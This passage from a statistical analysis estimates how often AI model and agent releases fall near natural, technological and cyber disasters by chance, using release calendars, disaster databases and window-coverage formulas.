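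Tracked models had releases on 63% of weekdays and 9% of weekend days. The changelog's weekday and Sunday figures are close to these, but its Saturday figure is higher. If the changelog uses UTC dates, some Saturday releases may have come out on Friday evening in California, where Anthropic has its headquarters. That would also explain why Saturdays have so many more releases than Sundays.

More recent entries fit the same pattern. The Claude Code changelog (Anthropic, 2026) has entries for seven of the twelve days from 30 October to 10 November. They fall on six of the eight weekdays, one of the two Saturdays and neither Sunday. The 4 November entry mentions version 2.1.288. AR's count ended 62 days earlier at 2.1.260, so the version number rose by at least 28 in that time, or about one step every 2.2 days.

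The changelog can also fill gaps in a list of model releases. It lists Claude Fable 5.2, which is missing from Anthropic's general release notes, under the correct date of 9 November.

### Codex and other agents

There seems to be no similar count for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, but its version numbers give a rough guide. The command-line version was at 0.144 in mid-July 2026, and OpenAI released 0.172.0 on 24 November, according to oaoage's *Codex CLI 0.172.0* (2026). That is an increase of 28 version numbers in a little over four months, or about one every five days.

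Version numbers are weaker evidence than a dated changelog. OpenAI may have skipped some numbers or used them only for test versions, so there may have been fewer full releases than steps in the version number. It also issues small corrections within a version, such as 0.144.1, which would raise the count. Counting only the steps, Codex seems to get a new numbered version less often than Claude Code, but including the corrections could close much of that gap.

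Many other agents have their own update schedules. A Hugging Face dataset of coding agents that use its site listed 13 in April 2026 and 22 in June, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and Replit. Some of this growth comes from better detection, because the system only started in April. In June, 38% of agent requests came from tools the company could not identify. The dataset measures use of Hugging Face, not the popularity of each agent.

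There is no reliable count of updates across all these products, but at least one of them very likely gets a new version on almost every weekday. Claude Code alone gets one on 60% of weekdays, so the others need only cover the remaining 40%. Sundays are less certain, because most software companies probably avoid releasing on them for the same reasons Anthropic does.

### Whether a bug-fix version should count

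A new version of Claude Code is a release by definition, because it is a changed agent product that outsiders can use. Whether it is relevant to a disaster is a separate question, which matters for events in which software could have played a part, such as a cyberattack or a computer network failure. Neither a new version of Claude Code nor the launch of a frontier model is relevant to an earthquake.

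Minor versions are worth counting because a small change can affect what an agent does without asking permission. In Claude Code's 9 November version, add-ons that Claude writes for itself began to turn on without approval in two of the program's modes. Calls that add-ons make to other tools also stopped triggering permission prompts, even where users had set a rule to be asked, though rules that forbid an action still applied. Anyone investigating an accident on 10 November that involved Claude Code would want to know about these changes.

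Other updates affect the model behind an agent. *Backport refreshed bundled model metadata to 0.144*, by the OpenAI developer sayan-oai, is a small correction to Codex that would give it new instructions for GPT-5.6 and update its information about permissions. The weights stayed the same, but instructions and permissions also influence an agent's behavior, and someone who tracks only new models would have missed the change.

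The case against counting minor versions is that most of their changes are trivial. Lines that begin with "fixed" have made up at least 56% of Claude Code's changelog every month since February 2026. Lines that begin with "added" fell from 41% in July 2025 to between 6% and 10% by mid-2026. The 10 November version had one change, which made a faster mode available through one of Google's cloud services. The changes the day before included new advice to Claude on which typefaces make good defaults, which could not plausibly cause a power failure.

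A compromise is to count only the versions that change a model, a permission or a default setting, but this removes very few. Six of the seven Claude Code entries from 30 October to 10 November include such a change, and the exception is the one-line version of 10 November. A typical version has about 26 lines, and although most are minor, at least one is nearly always more important. Seven entries are a small sample, and versions from 2025, with about two lines each, would probably give a different result.

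Version dates also miss some changes. Claude Code regularly fetches feature flags, which are settings that Anthropic can switch on or off from its own servers, so an agent can behave differently on a day with no new version. A setting added on 6 November lets users turn off this fetching. Many people will also still be running an older version on the day a new one is released.

The argument for leaving minor versions out of the main count is stronger, mainly because agent updates alone would make nearly every weekday a release day. They belong in a separate release set, to show how many chance overlaps come from agent updates and how many from models. However, minor versions matter a great deal when a disaster demonstrably involved a particular agent. The relevant version is then the one installed on the affected machine, which may be weeks older than the latest release.

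## What counts as a sudden disaster, and how often disasters happen

The number of overlaps depends on how both releases and disasters are defined. A sudden disaster is a harmful event that starts on a definite day, happens in a specified area and does at least a specified amount of harm. Depending on the area and the minimum harm, a year can have several hundred sudden disasters or none. How sudden the start must be usually matters less.

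The main worldwide register is the Emergency Events Database, or EM-DAT. CRED, a disaster research center at the University of Louvain in Belgium, has run it since 1988. An event enters the database if it meets any one of four conditions:

- at least 10 reported deaths, including missing people
- at least 100 people reported affected, which includes the injured and the homeless
- a state of emergency
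- a call for international assistance

By this rule there were 358 natural disasters in 2025, according to the EM-DAT database's annual report, *Earth, Wind & Fire* (2026). The average for 2005 to 2024 was 377 a year, or about one a day. Both figures leave out epidemics and technological accidents.

The total number of disasters varies less from year to year than the numbers of particular types, such as storms. In 2025 the total was 5% below average, but there were 156 storms, 44% more than the average of 108, according to Mongabay's *Disaster impacts in 2025 were typical despite no mega disasters* (2026). An average rate therefore predicts next year's total better than it predicts next year's number of storms.

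The figure for 2025 will probably grow as late additions are made. A year earlier, EM-DAT's *A Hot and Stormy Year* (2025) gave an average of 371 disasters a year for 2004 to 2023. The average for 2005 to 2024 is six higher. Replacing 2004 with 2024 could account for that rise only if 2024 had about 120 more disasters than 2004. Late additions to other years more likely explain most of it.

### Disasters without a starting day

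Droughts don't count as sudden disasters. They develop slowly, sometimes over years, and their onset is hard to detect, as Our World in Data's *Global reported natural disasters by type* (2026) explains. The drought that left 16.2 million people in Syria needing assistance in 2025 was part of a longer one across the Tigris and Euphrates basins, so no particular week of AI releases came just before it. The 2024 report included only droughts declared that year, so even a precise date may be the date of an official decision rather than of the drought's onset.

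The annual report's chart shows about 7 droughts in 2025 and 16 in an average year. Excluding droughts leaves about 351 sudden-onset disasters in 2025 and about 361 in an average year.

Heatwaves and cold spells are harder to classify. They have a rough starting date, but researchers often have to estimate the deaths afterwards from mortality statistics. In an extreme case, the 62,557 deaths from Europe's 2024 heatwaves were missing from that year's annual report and entered the database only later, according to *The 2024 Emergency Events Database Archive* (2026). Wildfires start on a definite day but may not reach a town until much later.

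Leaving out droughts, wildfires and episodes of extreme temperature would shorten the 2024 list by only 13%. The Asian Disaster Reduction Center's *Natural Disaster Databook 2024*, which breaks down EM-DAT's data by type, lists 147 storms, 142 floods and 51 disasters of those three types combined. Subtracting the 51 from EM-DAT's total of 393 leaves 342.

The cut would be far larger on a list with many heatwaves. World Weather Attribution, which studies how climate change affects extreme weather, identified 157 extreme events with humanitarian impact in 2025, according to Noticias Ambientales' *2025*. Removing the 49 heatwaves, seven droughts and three cold spells leaves 98.

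Some floods also lack a useful date. Pakistan's 2025 monsoon floods lasted from June to September and peaked in mid-August. The database has fields for the start and end days but not the peak, so a 7-day window before the start would miss any release in the week before the worst flooding. The flood that hit the Nigerian town of Mokwa on 28 May is much easier to date.

### How much harm is enough

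Most of the disasters in the database are small. The ten deadliest of 2025 caused 11,375 of that year's 16,607 deaths, and the other 348 killed an average of 15 people each. Few people outside the affected country are likely to have heard of most of them or wondered whether AI was involved.

Raising the death threshold shortens the list quickly. Only five entries for 2025 had 1,000 or more deaths: earthquakes in Myanmar and Afghanistan, Cyclone Senyar in Indonesia, and floods in Nigeria and Pakistan. The 2024 report listed three: heatwaves in Saudi Arabia and the United States, and a severe winter in Afghanistan. None of these was sudden, so a count of sudden disasters with at least 1,000 deaths in one country would have been zero that year.

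A threshold based on money selects different events. *Billion-dollar disasters hit near-record in 2025* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the science nonprofit Climate Central counted 23 weather and climate disasters in the United States in 2025 that each did more than $1 billion of damage. Climate Central took over such counts after the Trump administration halted the federal database. A dollar threshold tends to include more events in rich countries, where the same storm destroys more expensive property.

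A low threshold is also a problem because small disasters often go unreported. Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues write in *EM-DAT* that the database's staff review news reports, reinsurers' reports and humanitarian agencies' documents, and require at least two sources before publishing an entry. They acknowledge that coverage is weaker in places such as sub-Saharan Africa. The true number of events that meet the entry rule is therefore higher than 358, by an unknown amount.

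Better reporting also explains most of the long-term rise in recorded disasters, according to both Delforge and colleagues and Our World in Data. ADRC treats the rise as a real increase in disasters, which is probably a mistake for most of the 20th century. The last 20 years are a much safer basis for a background rate than the whole record.

### One storm, several entries

Of the 358 disasters in 2025, 175 were in Asia, 93 in the Americas, 63 in Africa, 22 in Europe and 5 in Oceania. The United States alone had 30, so someone who looks only at US disasters has about a twelfth as many to match with AI releases as someone who looks at the whole world.

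The database has a separate entry for each country a disaster affects, so the worldwide total counts some disasters more than once. Cyclone Senyar appears twice among the ten deadliest disasters of 2025, with 1,109 deaths in Indonesia and 276 in Thailand, where it worsened floods that had already begun. Hurricane Melissa affected 7.6 million people across Haiti, Cuba, the Dominican Republic and Jamaica, but it is missing from the list of the ten disasters that affected the most people because its total is split by country.

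EM-DAT lists death tolls for the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami in twelve countries, from 165,708 in Indonesia to one in Kenya. One death would not normally be enough for an entry, but according to EM-DAT's *Frequently asked questions*, the thresholds apply to the disaster as a whole, so every affected country can have its own entry.

Anyone with the full data can merge the duplicates, because entries for the same disaster have identifiers with the same year and serial number but different country codes. The annual reports don't give a merged total.

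Duplicate entries have less effect on the expected share of overlaps than on how confident we can be in a count. If Senyar reached both countries within a day or two, its two entries will usually both have a release close in time or both lack one, so counting them as separate evidence makes the sample look larger than it is.

In other cases, EM-DAT records several events as one disaster. Typhoon Wipha and two other storms that hit the Philippines in July 2025 share one entry, which lists 11.1 million people affected. The tornadoes that struck the United States from 13 to 16 March also count as one disaster. According to EM-DAT, its count depends on how its sources group events.

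Even after merging, there would probably be several sudden disasters a week. At 351 a year, almost every AI release is followed within a week by one somewhere in the world.

### Large earthquakes

Earthquakes are easier to count because seismologists measure them whether or not they do harm. They are also a good check on how often disasters and AI releases overlap by chance, since AI cannot cause earthquakes.

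The US Geological Survey (USGS) expects 16 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more in a year, based on records since about 1900, according to *Why are we having so many (or so few) earthquakes?* The yearly number has varied from 6 in 1989 to 23 in 2010.

Italy's National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology analyzed the USGS catalogue and got a lower average of 13.9, according to *Are strong earthquakes really becoming more frequent around the world?* The institute counted 16 such earthquakes in 2025 and 11 in 2026 up to 15 August. It considered the catalogue adequate only from 1950, which probably explains the lower average.

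The lower average of 13.9 large earthquakes a year fits the quiet years better than 16 does. Between them, the two institutes list four years since 1950 with seven or fewer large earthquakes: 1986, 1988, 1989 and 2017. If earthquakes follow a Poisson process with an average of 16 a year, the probability of a year that quiet is about 1%, and we would expect fewer than one since 1950. With an average of 13.9, the probability is about 3%, and we would expect two or three.

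The choice has little effect on the number of overlaps. Using the lower rate reduces the share of releases followed by a large earthquake within 7 days from 27% to 24%.

Magnitude is a poor measure of harm. Global News reported that in the summer of 2026, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake killed 38 people in Japan, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake killed nearly 300 in Colombia, and a pair of earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 killed more than 6,000 in Venezuela. A list that starts at magnitude 7 would also leave out the second-deadliest disaster of 2025, a magnitude 6.0 earthquake that killed about 2,200 people in Afghanistan that August.

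Lowering the threshold to magnitude 6 would include it, but would also raise the average to about 140 earthquakes a year, most of which do little damage. EM-DAT's data for 2024 include only 20 earthquakes and volcanic eruptions combined.

### Industrial and transport accidents

AI is a more plausible cause of a factory explosion or a train crash than of an earthquake, because people can use it to run machinery or write the software that controls it. EM-DAT records these accidents as technological disasters and applies the same four conditions to them, according to its *Entry Criteria*.

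There were 5,390 technological disasters from 2000 to 2021, or about 245 a year, according to CRED's *Technological Disasters* (2022). Most were transport accidents:

| Type of accident | Average per year, 2000–2021 |
|---|---|
| Road | 91 |
| Water | 45 |
| Air and rail combined | About 33 |
| Industrial and miscellaneous | About 76 |

The road accidents mostly involve buses and trucks, since a car crash rarely kills ten people. Many of the accidents at sea from 2016 to 2018 were sinkings of migrant boats in the Mediterranean. Neither kind of accident has any obvious connection to AI, so the number of disasters that people might blame on AI is far below 245 a year.

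Industrial and miscellaneous accidents are closer to what a critic of AI would have in mind. EM-DAT's *Complex and Technological Hazards* counts accidents at factories as industrial and accidents in places such as houses as miscellaneous. But even these categories include the 2015 crowd crush at Mina, near Mecca, which killed about 2,000 people.

The average is also out of date, because the number of technological disasters fell by about 12 a year over the period. CRED suspects that underreporting contributed to a sharp drop in transport accidents in 2020. If the decline had continued at the same rate, there would have been about 80 technological disasters in 2024.

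The real number of technological disasters was probably higher. *The 2024 Emergency Events Database Archive* lists 604 disasters for 2024, apparently of all kinds. Subtracting the 393 natural disasters in the annual report leaves 211, but some of those must be epidemics or natural disasters that the staff added late, such as the European heatwaves. A reasonable guess is 100 to 200 technological disasters a year.

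EM-DAT's *General Definitions and Concepts* limits technological disasters to unintentional accidents, so the database leaves out deliberate harm such as conflict, violence and terrorism. A cyberattack that shut down a hospital would not count, however many people it killed.

### Blackouts, outages, cyberattacks, plane crashes and market falls

Of all disasters, people would probably most readily blame AI for computer and network failures, which are also the hardest to count. These failures rarely kill ten people directly, so a register of deaths and injuries misses most of them. There seems to be no official worldwide register of blackouts, internet outages or cyberattacks. The rates below for those three are rough estimates based on well-known cases and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

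PreventionWeb's *Technological hazard* describes how the failure of one part of a complex system can cascade through the rest. A fault on one power line can black out a country this way. US utilities must tell the Department of Energy when at least 50,000 customers lose power for an hour or more. Such outages happen dozens of times a year in the US alone, mostly because of storms.

National blackouts are rarer. Sri Lanka, Chile and Cuba each had one between 9 February and 28 April 2025, and Spain and Portugal shared another. Four in 79 days is a rate of about 18 a year, but that period was unusually busy, so several a year is a safer estimate.

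**Cloud and internet outages.** Amazon's cloud business publishes a report on each of its most serious failures, about one a year on average. Other companies set their own thresholds for what to report, so adding up the reports would not give a consistent count. Major outages hit Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare within 30 days in October and November 2025. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. There are probably a few outages on this scale each year. Outages of AI services need to be treated separately, because an AI release can cause one.

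**Cyberattacks.** The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, keeps a list of significant cyber incidents. It includes attacks on governments, defense companies and technology companies, as well as crimes that cost more than $1 million. The list grows by roughly 100 incidents a year. Many are spying operations that did no visible damage, and victims often discover an intrusion months after it began. The listed date may therefore be when the attack was announced, so it can't be used to tell whether a new model came out shortly before the attack.

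Cyberattacks that spread around the world within days are much rarer, with perhaps two or three a decade. The best-known examples, WannaCry and NotPetya, came about six weeks apart in 2017.

**Airliner crashes.** The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted one fatal airline accident in 2023 and seven in 2024. An accident counts as fatal if even one person dies, so some of these were much smaller than the crashes that dominate the news. The count excludes private and military flights. Crashes are one of the easier classes to check because they have exact dates and are investigated thoroughly.

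**One-day market crashes.** Stock indexes provide a complete record, so the only difficulty is choosing a threshold. A 7% fall is a natural choice because a drop of that size in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, halts trading for 15 minutes. The index closed down at least 7% on nine days from 1987 to 2025: two in October 1987, four in the last four months of 2008 and three in March 2020.

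Crashes happened about once every four years if each day is counted separately, but once every 13 years if all the days in a crisis are counted as one. Counting crises gives a better background rate because the days within each one were clearly not independent. Closing prices also don't show crashes that reverse within hours, such as the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which automated trading played a part.

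### Background rates

The table below lists the classes of disaster from most to least frequent. The same earthquake can appear in several rows, so adding the rates would count some disasters more than once.

| Class of disaster | Rate per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters except droughts, one entry per country | 350–360 | EM-DAT, 2025 and 20-year average |
| Technological disasters | 100–200 | Estimate from CRED and the 2024 archive |
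| Earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more | 140 | Average since 1950 |
| Significant cyber incidents | About 100 | Rough estimate |
| Industrial and miscellaneous accidents | 76 | CRED, 2000–2021 |
| Natural disasters in the United States | 30 | EM-DAT, 2025 |
| US weather disasters above $1 billion | 23 | Harvey, 2025 |
| Earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more | 14–16 | Long-term averages |
| National blackouts | Several | Rough estimate |
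| Fatal airliner accidents | 1–7 | 2023 and 2024 |
| Sudden natural disasters with 1,000 or more deaths in one country | 0–5 | EM-DAT, 2024 and 2025 |
| Major cloud or internet outages | A few | Rough estimate |
| Earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more | 1 | USGS, long-term average |
| Cyberattacks that spread worldwide within days | 0.2–0.3 | Rough estimate |
| Market crises with a one-day fall of 7% or more | About 0.1 | S&P 500, 1987–2025 |

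## How near is near: the window and the share of days it covers

Coverage is the share of calendar days on which a disaster would have a release inside its window. It depends only on the release dates and the length of the window, so calculating it requires no disaster data, and it is the same for a class with one disaster a year as for a class with 350.

With a 7-day window, a release covers seven days, but how many of them it adds to coverage depends on when the next release comes. If the next release is 12 days later, the first covers seven of those days and leaves five uncovered. If the next is only three days later, the first adds just three days, because the second covers the rest. Each release adds the gap before the next release or the length of the window, whichever is shorter:

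Coverage = sum of min(gap, window) ÷ number of days in the period

This works for any calendar, however irregular. Calendars with a simple pattern have shorter formulas.

### Even, random and bunched releases

If releases come at perfectly regular intervals, coverage is the window divided by the gap, up to 100%. Keenable found that by July 2026 the average time between new leaders in one benchmark index was 28.2 days. If new leaders arrived exactly that far apart, a 7-day window would cover 25% of days. Keenable's broader count had 84 language models in 2025. Spread evenly, they would be 4.3 days apart, and the same window would cover every day. Even spacing gives the highest coverage possible for a given number of releases, because the windows don't overlap until every day is covered.

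Real releases are less regular, and a Poisson process is a closer model of them. At 84 releases a year, any given hour has about a 0.96% chance of a release and a 99.04% chance of none. A 7-day window has 168 hours, and the chance that all of them are empty is 0.9904 multiplied by itself 168 times, or about 20%. Using shorter and shorter slices of time instead of hours leads to the exact formula:

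Coverage = 1 − e^(−rate × window)

Here *e* is about 2.718, and the rate and the window must use the same unit of time. Coverage is 80% for 84 releases a year and 22% for one new benchmark leader every 28 days.

The release rate times the length of the window is the average number of releases in a window. If that average is one, the windows cover 63% of days. They cover 86% if it is two and 95% if it is three. Each additional release or day of window adds less coverage than the one before, and coverage never reaches 100%.

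Bunched releases cover fewer days. OpenAI launched all six GPT-5.6 models on one day. If every release came in a launch of six, 84 releases would make only 14 launches a year. The Poisson formula still works if the rate counts launches instead of models:

Coverage = 1 − e^(−launch rate × window)

That gives 24%. Releases bunched over several days cover slightly more days than releases that all come at once. With a 7-day window, six releases cover seven days if they all come on the same day, 12 if they come on six consecutive days, and 42 if they are at least a week apart.

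| How 84 releases a year arrive | Coverage with a 7-day window |
|---|---|
| Evenly, one every 4.3 days | 100% |
| Independently, at random | 80% |
| In 14 launches of six, at random | 24% |

Keenable's 84 is a count of models, and some of them probably came out on the same day, so the true coverage for 2025 was probably somewhat below 80%.

### July to October 2026, day by day

Excluding aliases and batch versions, LMMarketCap lists releases from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google on 14 of the 115 days from 9 July to 31 October 2026. Developer notes from Google and Anthropic confirm the tracker's five dates for each of those two companies. The last two columns below show how many days each release adds to coverage.

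| Release day | Lab | Days until the next release day | Added by a 7-day window | Added by a 14-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | OpenAI | 12 | 7 | 12 |
| 21 July | Google | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 24 July | Anthropic | 20 | 7 | 14 |
| 13 August | Google | 19 | 7 | 14 |
| 1 September | Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 September | Google | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 September | OpenAI | 18 | 7 | 14 |
| 22 September | OpenAI, Anthropic | 6 | 6 | 6 |
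| 28 September | Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 29 September | OpenAI | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 October | Google | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 October | Anthropic | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 13 October | Google | 13 | 7 | 13 |
| 26 October | OpenAI | 6 (to the end of the period) | 6 | 6 |
| Total | | 115 | 68 | 100 |

A 7-day window covers 68 of the 115 days, or 59%. A 14-day window covers 100 days, or 87%. Coverage passes half with a 6-day window and reaches 100% with a 20-day window.

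The 47 days that a 7-day window does not cover fall into five stretches. The longest are 31 July to 12 August, 20 to 31 August and 11 to 21 September. The magnitude 7.4 earthquake in Colombia on 10 August was in the first of these, so it has no match among the three labs' releases. The Flores earthquake five days later matches the release of Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Coverage also rose during the period, from 44% up to the end of August to 72% after that, because the three labs had four release days in the first part and ten in the second. The 59% figure is an average, so it would be wrong for a list of disasters that all happened in August.

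The period begins on 30 June, when Google and Anthropic both released models. Starting on a release day could have inflated coverage, but it made little difference. Coverage would be 60% if the period began on 1 July instead.

### How the formulas compare

With a 7-day window, fourteen evenly spaced release days would cover 85% of the period. The actual release days cover 59%, close to the 57% given by the Poisson formula.

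Most of the remaining difference arises because a Poisson process can put two launches on one day, while the 14 release days are all different days. If every day independently has a 14 in 115 chance of being a release day, the chance that seven days in a row have no release is (1 − 14/115)^7, or 40%. Coverage is then 60%, which almost exactly matches the calendar. So over a week, the three labs' launches are spread about as they would be if the labs ignored each other's dates.

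With a 14-day window, the releases cover 87% of days, slightly more than the 82% expected under a Poisson model. The longest gap was 20 days, while 14 random dates in a period of this length would typically leave a longest gap of about 27 days. These differences may be luck, since 14 dates are too few to show whether the labs avoid long gaps between releases.

The Poisson formula is good enough for a quick estimate if the rate counts release days rather than models. The three labs released 27 models on those 14 days, and a rate of 27 in 115 days gives 81%, which is far too high.

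### Coverage by release set and window

The same method works for any set of releases. The table uses the tracker's dates, except in the fifth row, which adds speech, video, robotics and music models from Google's notes.

| Release set | Release days | Same day | 3 days | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 4% | 13% | 30% | 54% | 92% |
| OpenAI | 5 | 4% | 13% | 30% | 48% | 77% |
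| Google | 5 | 4% | 13% | 30% | 59% | 97% |
| All three labs | 14 | 12% | 30% | 59% | 87% | 100% |
| All three labs, with Google's specialist models | 19 | 17% | 39% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| All tracked developers | 55 | 48% | 86% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The three labs had five release days each, and a 7-day window covers 30% of the period for all of them. Longer windows cover a different share for each lab because their releases are spaced differently. OpenAI's first two release days were 57 days apart, so even a 30-day window leaves 27 days between them uncovered. Google never went more than 34 days without a release.

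The labs' individual shares add up to about 90%, but their windows together cover only 59% of days because many of them overlap. On 4 September, for example, all three labs had released something within the previous four days.

The 14-day and 30-day figures for Anthropic and Google include releases from before the period. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June. With a 30-day window, that release covers every day from 9 July until Claude Opus 5 came out on the 24th, and leaving it out would lower Anthropic's 30-day coverage from 92% to 79%. A calendar therefore needs releases going back at least one full window before its start date.

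Counting Google's specialist models raises the three labs' 7-day coverage from 59% to 76%. The models add five release days: 30 July (robotics), 26 August (transcription), 27 August (video), 3 September (music) and 15 September (voice). Two of these fall in the long August gap. For Google alone, counting these models and the speech models it released on 22 September raises coverage from 30% to 56%.

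The tracker may have more omissions like these. It has no entry for GPT-Live 1, a voice model that OpenAI says reached the API on 10 September. If that was the first time outsiders could use the model, the share of days covered would rise from 76% to 79%. If ChatGPT users already had it, the API launch was not a new release.

With every tracked developer included, a 7-day window covers all 115 days. The longest gap between release days was seven days, from 9 to 16 July. A disaster on 15 July would have had one release day in its window, that of GPT-5.6, six days earlier. A 6-day window would miss 15 July.

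### Weekends and short windows

Nearly all releases come out on weekdays, so the coverage of a short window depends on the day of the week. The 3-day window for a Monday disaster runs from Saturday to Monday and contains only one working day. With all tracked developers included, the 3-day window covers 86% of days overall but only 10 of the 16 Mondays.

A window of 7 or 14 days contains each day of the week equally often, so the weekly pattern cancels out. This doesn't happen with 10 or 30 days, which is a good reason to choose a whole number of weeks. For windows shorter than a week, it is better to calculate coverage separately for each day of the week, especially for a class of disaster that has its own weekly pattern, such as market crashes.

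### Windows on both sides

People often say two events happened "around the same time," which allows the release to come after the disaster. A two-sided version of the 7-day window includes the day of the disaster and the six days on either side, or 13 days in total. For the three labs, this raises the share of days covered from 59% to 84%.

A backward-looking 13-day window also covers 84% of days. Coverage depends on the window's total length, and except at the edges of the period, the split between days before and after the disaster doesn't matter. Switching from "in the week before" to "within a week either way" therefore roughly doubles the window, although the two phrases sound similar.

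A two-sided window also requires including releases from after the period ends, because they can cover its last days. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. If the window extended 13 days in each direction, that release would cover 27 to 31 October, which no other Anthropic model does.

A release cannot cause a disaster that has already happened, so counting releases that follow a disaster mostly adds chance overlaps. A model could cause harm before its release, such as during its developer's own tests, but there is no reason to expect this in the week before launch in particular. A two-sided window is therefore a poor way to look for such incidents.

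"In the same week" is ambiguous too. If it means the same calendar week, Monday to Sunday, then 51% of the days in the period fell in a week with a release from one of the three labs. If the claim is only that a disaster and a release fell in the same month, the figure is 100%, since each of the four months had at least one release.

### What a one-day error does

Release dates and disaster dates can each be a day off, most often because of time zones. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) is timestamped 6:36 p.m. Eastern time on Thursday 3 September, when it was already Friday morning in Beijing. The tracker LMMarketCap dates the model to Friday the 4th, and the table of release days above follows it.

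The tracker dates GPT-6 Astra later than 3 September, the correct date according to OpenAI's announcement. With the date corrected, a disaster on 10 September no longer falls within a 7-day window of any release. Losing that one day lowers total coverage only slightly, from 59.1% to 58.3%.

Trackers can also list a release too early or too late. LMMarketCap lists DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 on 12 August and Qwen3.8 Max (0902) on 3 September. If the numbers in those names are dates, the tracker is a day early for the first and a day late for the second, so no single time-zone correction would fix both.

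Such errors barely change total coverage because they mostly just change which days are covered. If every release moved by one day in the same direction, coverage would be the same except at the edges of the period. But the errors can change whether a disaster near the edge of a window counts.

The bigger danger is that someone unsure of a date will accept either possibility, which in effect lengthens the window. Each day added to the window covers one more day for every gap longer than the current window. Five of the gaps between the three labs' releases are longer than seven days, so an 8-day window covers 73 days (63%) instead of 68. Allowing a one-day error in either direction makes the window nine days long and raises coverage to 68%.

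An 8-day window can also arise by accident, because "within seven days" might mean a 7-day window or a difference of up to seven days between the dates, which spans eight calendar days. The best remedy is to convert times to UTC when the hour is known and otherwise to take all dates from one source. Coverage and overlaps should use the same rule, because counting overlaps with an 8-day window and comparing them with the coverage of a 7-day window would make chance overlaps look like a real effect.

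### How soon would real harm come?

The best window depends on how soon after release a model or agent would cause harm. This differs greatly between kinds of harm, so nothing about AI makes seven days the right choice. A faulty agent update could delete someone's files within hours. A criminal who uses a new model to find security flaws needs access to the model and then time to plan an attack. Harm from ordinary use can happen on any day people use the model.

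Even for fast harm, the release date may be the wrong starting point. Semafor reported that OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Astra to businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities. People outside that group could not use the model in an attack until access widened. In July, OpenAI rolled out GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT to paying subscribers, but not to people on its free and Go plans. A window that starts on 9 July is therefore little help in assessing harm to people who use ChatGPT for free.

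Models also stay available long after launch. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives an earliest retirement date for each active model, always a year after launch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available for 14 months, from 29 September 2025 to 30 November 2026. On 10 August 2026, twelve Claude models were in service, some only for approved organizations, although the tracker listed no release from any of the three big labs for more than two weeks. The lack of a recent release therefore doesn't rule out a model's involvement in a disaster.

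Some people also keep using a model for months after its release. *State of AI* (2026) looked at traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and found that about 40% of the users who took up Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using that model in the fifth month. Most other groups of users left faster. Still, a model that keeps even a fifth of its early users for five months has many chances to cause harm long after its launch.

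Use of a model can also grow for a long time before it falls. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 scientific papers that cited them, and separated papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it. Models released in 2019 reached peak use after about four years, and models released in 2023 after about 18 months. The time to peak fell by an average of 27% with each later release year. If that trend continued, models from 2026 would peak after about seven months.

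Scientific use changes slowly. Papers come out months after the research, so a model's use peaks before its mentions in papers do. But Trišović had to leave out models whose use was still rising, which makes the typical time to peak look shorter than it is. The peak probably comes much sooner for programmers, who can switch models in minutes, but none of this evidence suggests that use, or the harm from it, is concentrated in the first week.

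### Dating the harm

A short window also requires knowing the day the harm began. Databases of AI incidents typically record the date of the report, which can be days to months later, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Its method estimates the usual delay and uses it to reconstruct when the incidents happened. This helps in counting incidents per month, but it can't show whether a particular incident fell within seven days of a release.

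*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 AI incidents, has stricter rules for dates. Its coders look for the earliest date of the harm itself, such as the first wrongful denial of a claim or the crash of a vehicle. They may not use the date of a lawsuit or a news article, and they may use a release date only for a system whose sole use is harmful, such as an app that makes fake nude images of people. When the evidence gives only a month or a year, they record only that.

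These rules also make sense for measuring overlaps. Using the release date as the start of the harm would create a perfect match every time. An incident dated only to a month should not be counted, because a 7-day window can't be applied to it, and matching by month would always find a release, since every month in this period had one from the three labs.

### Longer windows catch more harm and more chance

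A longer window is more likely to include harm that a release caused, but it also covers a larger share of days. Whether lengthening it is worthwhile depends on how quickly the harm comes. The table compares two invented cases. In the fast one, half of the harm comes within three days of release, half of the remainder within the next three, and so on. In the slow one, the harm is spread evenly over 180 days.

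| | 3 days | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast harm inside the window | 50% | 80% | 96% | Over 99% |
| Slow harm inside the window | 2% | 4% | 8% | 17% |
| Days covered by the three labs' releases | 30% | 59% | 87% | 100% |

A window of three to seven days works best for harm that soon follows a release. The share of that harm it includes is about 20 percentage points higher than the share of days it covers. The difference falls to nine points at 14 days and disappears at 30, because every day is then close enough to a release that the window includes every disaster, whether or not AI caused it.

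None of the windows in the table is useful for slow harm. A 7-day window misses 96% of it, and many of the missed cases would still count as overlaps because another release came out that week. For example, if a model released in March causes an accident in September, the accident's 7-day window may well contain a new model that had nothing to do with it.

With fewer releases, an investigator can use a longer window without covering more of the period. Anthropic's releases alone cover 54% of days with a 14-day window, slightly less than the three labs cover with a seven-day window. Claude Opus 5 alone, with a 30-day window, covers 24 July to 22 August, or 26% of the period. If an investigator learns from a failed computer system's logs that it was running Claude Opus 5, they can reasonably look at a month or more after that model's release and ignore the other 13 release days in the table.

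## How many overlaps chance produces in a year

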